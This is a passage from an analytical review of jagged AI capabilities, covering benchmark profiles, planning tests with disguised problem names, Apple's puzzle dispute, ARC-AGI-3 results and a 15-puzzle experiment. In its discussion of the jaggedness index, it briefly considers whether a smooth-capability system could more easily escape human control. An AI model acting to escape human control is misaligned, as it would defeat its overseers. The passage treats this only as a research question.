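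Others place generality in the data. A capable mind can be described as a general learning method with some data, or as an ordinary learning method with very general data. The moon landing is impressive on either description. On the first, brains that evolved on the savannah solved a problem unlike anything their ancestors had faced, while on the second, engineers with years of experience of rockets extended existing knowledge that included centuries of physics. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that humans owe their success more to accumulated culture than to individual brainpower, and Ngo leaned the same way in 2021.

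If generality comes from data, a model's weaknesses should match the gaps in its training data, much as the separate-skills view predicts. But varied data may also produce a shared skill, if Yudkowsky was right that training finds shared patterns before separate solutions. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could train two copies of the same network on equal amounts of data, one on a few domains and the other on many, then test both in a domain that neither has seen.

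## Measured ability profiles of frontier models

A model that answers 13 of 15 questions in a mathematics contest but solves only 41% of a set of visual puzzles may have uneven abilities, or the contest may be easier than the puzzles. Raw scores on different tests have no common unit, so anyone measuring how uneven a model's abilities are has to choose one, usually human performance.

### The jaggedness index

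At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to express a model's jaggedness as a single number. For each task they take a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, and compare the model's score with the scores of a group of people. If the model scores *x*, the people average *μ*, and their standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical person is from the average) is *σ*, then the model's standardised score is

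*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*.

They then clip the standardised scores at a limit *C*, for example 3, so that a score of 8 counts as 3 and a score of −5 counts as −3. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all *N* tasks:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z* − *z̄*)² ],

where *z̄* is the average of the clipped scores. An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task. The maximum is *C*.

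The worked example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. The mathematics test was the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 15-question contest for strong high-school students. People averaged 6.24 correct answers with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model averaged 13.20, so its standardised score was (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. The visual reasoning test was ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver works out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. People averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model got 41%, a standardised score of −1.02. If human scores are normally distributed, the model is in about the top 3% for mathematics and the bottom 16% for visual reasoning. The two standardised scores average 0.49 and each is about 1.50 from that average, so *J* = 1.50.

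Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method. They used only two tasks, they do not endorse either benchmark, and they compare a model without tools to people without tools. They also point out that jaggedness is a human-centred concept, since a model with exactly the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth. (They calculate a lower index for a later Gemini model from the same two tasks.)

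The result depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics score compares it with contestants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the visual score compares it with people in general. Most adults would get few of the contest questions right, so the model would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics if it were compared with them. The index would then be about 2.0.

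Clipping scores at 3 standard deviations keeps a single superhuman score from dominating the rest, but it also hides unevenness above that limit, which matters more as models improve. A model that is 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 12 above them on another gets a 3 for both, so its abilities on the two tasks count as perfectly even.

The index's main weakness for judging whether steering skill is general is that it doesn't show where a model's gaps are, so the full profile is more useful for this purpose. A model that scores 2 on three tasks and −1 on a fourth has an index of 1.30 whether the fourth task is planning or reading clocks. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may be less likely to escape human control than a smooth one, because it would need people to bridge its gaps. That is plausible if the gap is in planning, but much less so if it is in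 reading clocks.

### A profile based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known full profile. It uses a standard classification from psychology to divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten groups, each worth ten points. A system that matches such an adult in everything would score 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

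GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. It got 9 points for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems, 6 for hearing and speech, 4 each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

At first sight, this profile matches what the shared-core view predicts. GPT-5 got full marks for planning, which is in the reasoning group, and its lowest scores were for memory, speed and vision, which are supporting abilities.

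But planning is worth only one point out of the hundred. The sample problem asks for a 14-day itinerary through three European cities, given a list of direct flights and a date for meeting a friend. The question gives all the relevant facts, and nothing goes wrong along the way. Steering also includes adjusting to results, and the closest test of that in the profile is a point for "adaptation", which tests whether the system can infer an unstated sorting rule from being told which of its guesses are right. Of these two points, the closest to steering in the profile, GPT-5 earned the one for planning but not the one for adaptation, which is hardly enough to support any view.

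Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of "capability contortions", in which developers use a model's strengths to cover up its weaknesses. For example, a model that cannot store memories can still work on a large program if the developer puts the whole program into its prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this workaround to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They recommend publishing the whole profile because a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired by amnesia.

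The profile is now old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-5. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors, which makes the unevenness harder to describe.

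### A profile built for workplace tasks

In a more recent study, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems from Google and OpenAI and found planning among their weakest abilities. They also asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires, and planning was among those that got the most weight in nearly every activity.

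Prunty and colleagues' test battery contains 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Benchmarks usually group questions by subject, such as medicine or navigation, which doesn't show what abilities each question requires. So the researchers wrote scales for 18 abilities, from 0 (not needed) to 5 (needed at a very high level), and had two language models rate every question on every scale. They dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings differed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight dimensions by combining abilities that the same questions tended to require.

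A statistical model then works backwards from each system's right and wrong answers to its level on each dimension. Suppose a question demands level *D* on some dimension and the system has level *c*. Its margin there is *m* = *c* − *D*. The model combines the margins on the *K* dimensions that the question requires into

*s* = *α* − log[ (1/*K*) Σ e^(−*m*) ],

where *α* is a constant shared by all the systems, and the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

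This formula gives most of the weight to the weakest ability. Suppose a question requires factual memory at level 2 and planning at level 3, and a system has levels of 6 and 2, so its margins are 4 and −1. If *α* is 0, its chance of success is 42%, whereas averaging the margins would give 82%. Excellent memory does little to make up for poor planning, much as when steering, knowledge and access are multiplied.

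These are the estimates from Prunty and colleagues, where one unit corresponds to one level of demand:

| Dimension | Average of six systems | Lowest | Highest | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.59 | 2.95 | 6.34 | 6.25 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 2.59 | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| Language | 4.02 | 2.22 | 5.03 | 5.03 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 2.21 | 5.06 | 4.90 |
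| Episodic memory (events) | 3.23 | 2.67 | 4.51 | 2.67 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 0.03 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | −0.51 | 2.05 | 1.44 |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | −0.34 | 1.58 | 0.27 |

Prunty and colleagues emphasise how similar the profiles are. Factual memory is the strongest dimension for five of the six systems, and the bottom three dimensions are weak almost throughout. The main exception is planning, which varies more between systems than any other dimension. Weak planning is not a fixed feature of language models, since GPT-4o-mini scores 0.03 on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 4.25, well above its own score for memory of events.

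The similarity may also come partly from the scales. Prunty and colleagues set the levels separately for each ability, and they say that level 4 on one scale need not be as demanding as level 4 on another. If the raters gave low levels to hard questions about object permanence, every system would look weak at it. Human scores would help to settle this, but the study has none. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes to profile systems against a human sample on ten abilities, but the profiles it shows are of hypothetical systems.

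The raw scores for the two abilities also differ much less than the estimates. The systems correctly answered 59% of the questions that require factual memory and 57% of those that require planning. These are mostly the same questions, since 99% of the battery requires some factual memory and 94% requires some planning. The large gap between the two estimates therefore depends on how the statistical model attributes wrong answers to particular abilities.

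Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose true ability levels they knew. The correlation between true and estimated levels ranged from 0.76 for instrumental reasoning to 0.92 for factual memory. They acknowledge that this shows the method works if abilities combine as the formula assumes, but not that abilities combine this way in real systems.

### Whether the weak dimensions measure steering

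The "action planning" and "instrumental reasoning" dimensions are more mixed in content than their names suggest, so they are less clear evidence that current systems are bad at steering outcomes.

Action planning and simulation combines four of the original abilities. Two of them, planning and imagining the results of possible actions, are clearly part of steering. The other two, remembering how to carry out learned procedures and reasoning about space and routes, are closer to supporting abilities. The researchers merged the four because the same questions tend to require them, so a system that plans well but confuses left and right would get a low score. This is a real possibility, since the battery has 2,000 questions from a planning benchmark and almost 3,000 about spatial relations and navigation, all in text.

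Instrumental reasoning combines understanding causes with recognising what an object, a person or a piece of information could be useful for. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, understanding causes is mostly prediction. Noticing that a coat hanger could unlock a car is closer to steering, although it also takes knowledge of coat hangers. Object permanence, the weakest dimension, means keeping in mind that things still exist when they are out of sight. It looks like a supporting ability, and Prunty and colleagues note that an external program could supply it by tracking the background situation.

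Systems that are better at planning do not tend to be better at instrumental reasoning. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest estimate for planning and the highest for instrumental reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is third in planning and last in instrumental reasoning. If both dimensions measured one steering skill, systems good at one should tend to be good at the other, so this seems to favour separate skills. The evidence is weak, though, because there are only six systems and the three weakest dimensions are also the hardest to separate statistically from others, so the estimate for one dimension may include successes that belong to another.

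The battery also leaves out much of what makes steering difficult. Of the questions that require planning, only 11% require it at level 3, and almost none require a higher level. The researchers dropped focusing on the task at hand and remembering to carry out one's plans, two abilities that are central to staying on target over a long task. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the battery has too little long-range planning and tool use, and that they tested models without the memory and tools that working systems often have.

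The software used to run a model can change its score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments with no instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

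A profile based on the first result would have recorded a serious weakness in exploring and planning. The second result shows that the same trained model could do the task almost perfectly once it kept its earlier reasoning. The shared-core view predicts that this kind of repair will work, and it worked without further training. The model could use its earlier reasoning well, but the standard software had not preserved it. This weakens the objection, which also applies to Ngo's forgetful agent, that holding on to one's reasoning is part of steering. Still, the result covers only one family of tasks, and outsiders can't check how much OpenAI had trained the model on similar ones.

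### Correlation across models and unevenness within one

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and people sometimes take this as evidence that their abilities are not very uneven. The research group Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

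Yet strong correlation across models is compatible with any amount of unevenness within each of them. Suppose three models get these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Running a shop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 |
| B | 60 | 30 |
| C | 80 | 50 |

The correlation is perfect, since the model that is best at mathematics is also best at running a shop, and so on down the list. But every model is 30 points worse at running a shop. A correlation compares each score with the average for the same test, so a gap that all the models share has no effect on it. (The gap is in raw points. To call it jaggedness, one would also need to know how people do on the two tests.)

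The correlation does not show that the models have a common core, either. Rich countries tend to have better roads and better hospitals because they can spend more on each, even though building roads and treating patients take different skills. Likewise, a developer with more computing power and data can improve a model's mathematics and its shopkeeping separately. The separate-skills view therefore also predicts that newer and larger models will be better at most things.

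Epoch AI gives a related warning about its own figures. Benchmarks that cover many years of models will agree more, because almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. For example, suppose two old models score 10 and 20 on one test and 20 and 10 on another, while two new models score 80 and 90 on the first and 90 and 80 on the second. The tests rank the models in opposite orders within each generation, but the rank correlation across all four models is 0.6. Correlations among models of about the same age and size would be better evidence on whether there is a common core.

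Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. One, general capability, accounted for most of it. A second, much smaller one separated models that are good at agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, from models that are good at vision and mathematics. If agentic tasks are where steering matters most, this is a hint that skill at steering varies partly independently of skill at mathematics. However, the second quantity was only borderline significant, and the analysis can't show whether the models differ in steering or in how much practice their developers gave them with tools.

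Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the study of letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one kind of skill can often predict ability at similar skills in people, but not in AI. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's correlations. One of her examples is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, and the size of the kiwis is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with such details added.

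This claim is too strong when applied to comparisons between models. If one model beats another at mathematics, that is a fairly good reason to expect it to be better at programming too. But Mitchell's examples concern whether a single model that solves one problem is likely to solve a similar one. A person who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly count Oliver's kiwis, but a model that solves them might have wrongly left out the small ones. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this, because a weakness that all models share does not change their ranking.

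Failure on the kiwi problem is also harder to blame on weak supporting abilities than most failures are. The models did better on the same problems without the extra detail, so they could read the text and do the arithmetic. They misjudged which facts matter, and a general steering skill would surely require that judgment. However, school problems rarely include numbers that the solver should ignore, so the models may have learned to use every number they see. An arithmetic problem also requires very little steering. It would be more telling if irrelevant details led models to choose badly in tasks that require a long sequence of actions.

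## Controlled tests of planning

Classical planning problems test steering more directly than school arithmetic does. Each problem lists the objects, their starting arrangement, the goal, and the available actions, including what each action requires and changes. The solver has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A program can check the answer by carrying out the actions, and researchers can make the problems harder by adding objects. Since everything is given as text, a model doesn't have to interpret images or have much outside knowledge.

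### Blocksworld under other names

The best-known domain of this kind is Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, moving one block at a time and always from the top of a stack. Blocksworld and Logistics, which involves moving packages between locations, are the two domains in *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues.

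PlanBench also contains disguised copies of both domains, which differ from the originals only in the names of actions, objects and properties. The deceptive copies use misleading words, so "pick up a block only if it is clear" might become "attack an object only if it is a province". The randomised copies use meaningless strings of letters and digits. The idea comes from Drew McDermott, who disguised a domain for a 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs did not depend on familiar subject matter.

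Disguised Blocksworld differs from the original only in its names, so anyone with a list of the name changes can convert a plan for one into a plan for the other. For a conventional planning program, the two versions are the same problem. A general skill at steering outcomes should therefore work on both, as long as the solver can follow the rules. If a model solves the original but fails the disguised version, its success probably depended on the words, and therefore on what it had read about stacking blocks.

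Renaming is about the smallest possible step to a new domain, because the structure of the problem stays the same. Failing a renamed problem is therefore strong evidence against domain-general planning, but passing is much weaker evidence for it. Some drop in performance would be unsurprising even in a general planner, if it has to read the problem. People would probably make more mistakes too if they had to remember which objects were provinces.

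Language models did very poorly in early tests. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems, 1 of the 600 deceptive copies and none of the randomised ones. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a language model trained specifically to write plans solved none of the disguised problems. It tended to answer with the actions of ordinary Blocksworld instead of following the rules it was given.

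OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the deceptive copies and 37.3% of the randomised ones. The problems were small, with three to five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 deceptive copies.

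*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) proposes testing a model by giving it the translation from the disguised names back to the ordinary ones. If the model can combine reasoning steps, this should remove most of the gap between its performance on the disguised and ordinary versions. A general planner held back only by the vocabulary would pass this test.

### Language models against dedicated planners

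The strongest models no longer fail almost completely under renaming. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with dedicated planning programs on 360 new problems. They later updated the study with newer models. The problems come from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition and are far larger than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some need more than a thousand steps.

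The models had no tools. Each prompt contained the rules, the problem, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The planners had 30 minutes per problem, and a validation program checked the models' plans. The strongest planner overall was Scorpion Maidu, which had won one track of the 2023 competition. These are the numbers of problems solved, out of 45 in each domain:

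| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running lifts) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
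| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **All 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner on the ordinary problems and nearly matched it on the ones disguised by renaming. Gemini solved about 6% fewer problems when they were disguised, compared with 26% fewer for GPT-5 and 41% fewer for DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model. Earlier models solved few problems or none. GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary problems and no disguised ones, and GPT-3.5 solved none of either kind.

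A model might recognise a familiar puzzle despite the disguise. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never recognised the other four domains. Disguising the problems reduced the number it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not. Memories of familiar puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success on the disguised problems.

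Supporting abilities may explain part of the remaining gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or word fragments). With a higher limit, it might have found a plan in those cases.

The scores are still very uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every Spanner problem but only 16 of the 45 Rovers problems, although both come as text in the same format. LAMA, a standard planning program in the same comparison, solved all 45 Miconic problems but only 15 Spanner problems and 10 Floortile problems. LAMA is a domain-general planner that applies the same search methods everywhere, and some domains suit those methods better than others. Even a system with a single planning procedure should therefore be expected to score unevenly across domains, so uneven scores alone do not show that a model has separate planning skills.

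The models also use far more computing power than the planners, which often need only seconds on one processor. The comparison covers only problems where any valid plan will do, and dedicated planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

Smaller and older models remain sensitive to names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced. It solved 27 with the original names, 19 with half of them replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. It attempted every problem, and the extra failures were malformed actions and actions that the rules did not allow at that point. Malformed actions are failures to follow the notation, but forbidden ones suggest that the model has lost track of where things are, which is closer to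 a failure of planning. With only 40 problems, the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Two abilities within planning

Planning may be more than one ability, even if it is not tied to particular words. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 1,040 questions about 13 planning domains. Some questions were about single steps, such as which actions are possible now, and others were about all the possibilities, such as which facts could ever become true.

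They then compared statistical models that assumed one, two, three or four underlying abilities. Their preferred version has two, and gives the chance of a correct answer as

*P* = *σ*(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × *σ*(*θ*₂ − *b*₂), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the system's levels on the two abilities, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty on each. A system that is 3 units above the difficulty on the first ability and 1 unit below it on the second succeeds about 0.95 × 0.27 = 26% of the time.

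Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Larger models and longer reasoning brought improvement in operational reasoning, which means working out what an action requires and what it changes. Models hardly improved at structural enumeration, which means reasoning about everything that could happen.

To locate the second weakness, they gave a 27-billion-parameter model a complete and correct list of reachable states. Its accuracy on one kind of question rose from 56.9% to 70.0%, so it could make some use of a search done for it. When they had it write a program to do the search, its accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because it translated the problem into code incorrectly. The list barely helped with the hardest kind of question, where accuracy rose from 6.9% to 10.0%. At least for models of this size, this weakness is a failure in planning itself, and tools did not fix it.

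The finding of two abilities is limited evidence for the separate-skills view, because both are components of planning that all 13 domains require, whereas that view is about skills that each belong to one domain. Adding the second ability also improved the statistical model only modestly, raising the share of correct predictions on answers held back for testing from 84.7% to 86.1%. The study included no frontier models, so the flat trend in the second ability may not hold for systems like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

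### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
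- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- Blocks World is the stacking puzzle again.

Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions of the puzzles, but reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Both kinds scored close to zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, which varied by puzzle and model. As reasoning models approached that size, they began to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

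Two other results seemed especially damaging. Even when the prompt explained how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same number of disks as before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed a three-pair River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had probably seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rarer on the web.

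Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointing out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and that the Apple team had scored models as failing on these impossible puzzles. This was a mistake in the experiment, but it does not affect the models' failure with three pairs, which is solvable.

The second objection concerned the length of the answers. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. At roughly ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well below that limit. Eight disks, for example, take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen argued that the models chose to cut long answers short, and some had written that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long.

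Lawsen then changed the format and asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This result shows that the models had learned the method, but it is weaker evidence about planning, because the standard program for this puzzle appears in many textbooks and a model could reproduce it from memory.

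Accumulated small errors could also explain much of the apparent collapse. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It would finish six disks 53% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks less than 1%. This looks like an abrupt loss of ability even though the model is equally reliable at every move. Accumulated errors don't fully explain the collapse, however, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

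Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably solved some with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Those puzzles take many moves, but many different sequences of moves solve them. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work, so the length of a solution was a poor measure of difficulty.

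In a test using the Tower of Hanoi, the model gave only a few moves at a time, which kept each answer short. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length was not the only cause of failure. Two copies of the model working together did worse, because they often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

The dispute did not explain away the models' difficulty with following a long procedure exactly, or with puzzles that have very few solutions. The first is mostly a failure of execution, because finding the method was not the problem. It still matters for steering, which includes staying on target. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* that a system that makes mistakes in basic procedures isn't acceptable just because people make mistakes too. That is a good argument about reliability, but a skill can be general even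 if it is unreliable.

These results describe models from the first half of 2025. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 later produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a Miconic problem without tools. A ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, so length alone should no longer be an obstacle. But Miconic involves running lifts, which is a different task from moving disks, and one long plan doesn't show how often such plans succeed.

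### Unfamiliar games

Planning problems come with a full statement of the rules, which people acting in the world rarely have. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive, turn-based two-dimensional games, requires a system to discover the rules for itself. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. GPT-6 Astra scored far better once it kept its earlier reasoning.

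Until recently, models were very poor at these games. With the standard testing software, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol's low score was strange, since it had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI found two causes in the software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also deleted the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the software to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public set of games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

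The next model was GPT-6 Astra. With the standard software, it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With software that preserved its reasoning and condensed long histories, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Memory therefore explains much, but not all, of the earlier failure. A similar repair left GPT-5.6 Sol below the average person, while Astra became nearly perfect. Astra was also about eight times better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard software. OpenAI must have improved something else between the two models, but it is unclear whether that was skill at discovering rules, skill at planning or practice with similar games.

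Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models that solved the games to need many more actions than people. It observes that the newest models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. This suggests that the hard part was working out the rules, which is mostly prediction, and that models planned competently once they knew the rules.

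Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand, noting where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. When it could run code, it wrote search programs and planners for individual games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* records that another system, Tycho, had already scored 100% on the public games in July 2026. Tycho could write a program that simulated a game's rules, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan.

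Near-perfect play in dozens of unfamiliar games is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the separate-skills view, unless the training data contained very similar games. But the games all have the same format, fixed rules and a definite end, so one could fairly count them as a single domain. ARC Prize says that Astra's result does not show that the model has general intelligence.

### The car-wash question

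One of the best-known recent failures involves a short question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Many models recommend walking, although the user has to drive to get the car there.

Felix Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models in early 2026 through Opper, a company that sells access to models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 42 chose to walk. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times:

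| Correct answers out of ten | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4 |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 |
| 0 | 33 models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model in the test |

The table shows which models failed in early 2026. All of the models in it predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5, so it cannot show whether the current flagships fail too.

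The wrong answers nearly always gave the short distance, the fuel saved and the benefit to the environment as reasons to walk. Those are good reasons on other trips, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which would be impossible with the car still at home.

This is a small planning failure, since the recommended action does not achieve the goal. The cause looks more like habit than inability, as with the altered riddle about the doctor. In informal trials, some models that had chosen to walk switched to driving once the user mentioned that the car was parked at home. This gave the models a fact that the question leaves unstated, but they still had to work out what followed from it. If this result holds up in larger tests, the weakness is in noticing unstated conditions. Everyday planning depends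 a good deal on noticing them, whereas planning benchmarks state every condition.

The question is also a poor measure of general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and old model, got it right every time, while the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro got it right only four times in ten. Perplexity's model Sonar answered correctly on its first attempt, reasoning that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving therefore pollutes less. In the next ten runs it gave much the same argument but concluded that one should walk.

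Of 10,000 people who answered the same forced-choice question, 71.5% correctly chose to drive, so GPT-5 did about as well as the average person. A model that always answers "walk" does much worse than people, but the gap is smaller than you would expect from the jokes about the question.

### A small model of the 15-puzzle

Outsiders can rarely check whether a commercial model's failure comes from a gap in its training data. The science writer Aatish Bhatia avoided this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026) by training a small language model from scratch on one puzzle, the 15-puzzle. The player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

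Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each one with an ordinary algorithm, and wrote each solution as a sentence in a tiny artificial language. The first 16 symbols give the starting board, each later symbol names the tile that moves next, and a full stop marks the end. Bhatia trained the network only on these sentences, to predict the next symbol as a language model does in pretraining. To play, the network receives the 16 symbols of a new board and continues the sentence.

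The trained network solved 99.9% of random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests it chose exactly the moves the algorithm would have chosen. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the test boards were new to it.

Bhatia then gave the network a board that was one move from completion. It made a few wrong moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so it wasn't guessing.

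The reason is that only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards will probably include none. The network was trained on the end of the puzzle a million times, but always as the last part of a longer solution.

The failure here is in steering. The network has perfect access to the board, and its play on other boards shows that it can apply the rules, but it lacks a way to compare the board with the goal and choose a move that removes the difference. It learned to continue a particular kind of solution, which is enough to reach the goal from almost every starting position but not from the easiest ones. Like KataGo, it fails on some problems within a domain where it usually succeeds, so a high score on typical problems doesn't guarantee a general skill even in that domain.

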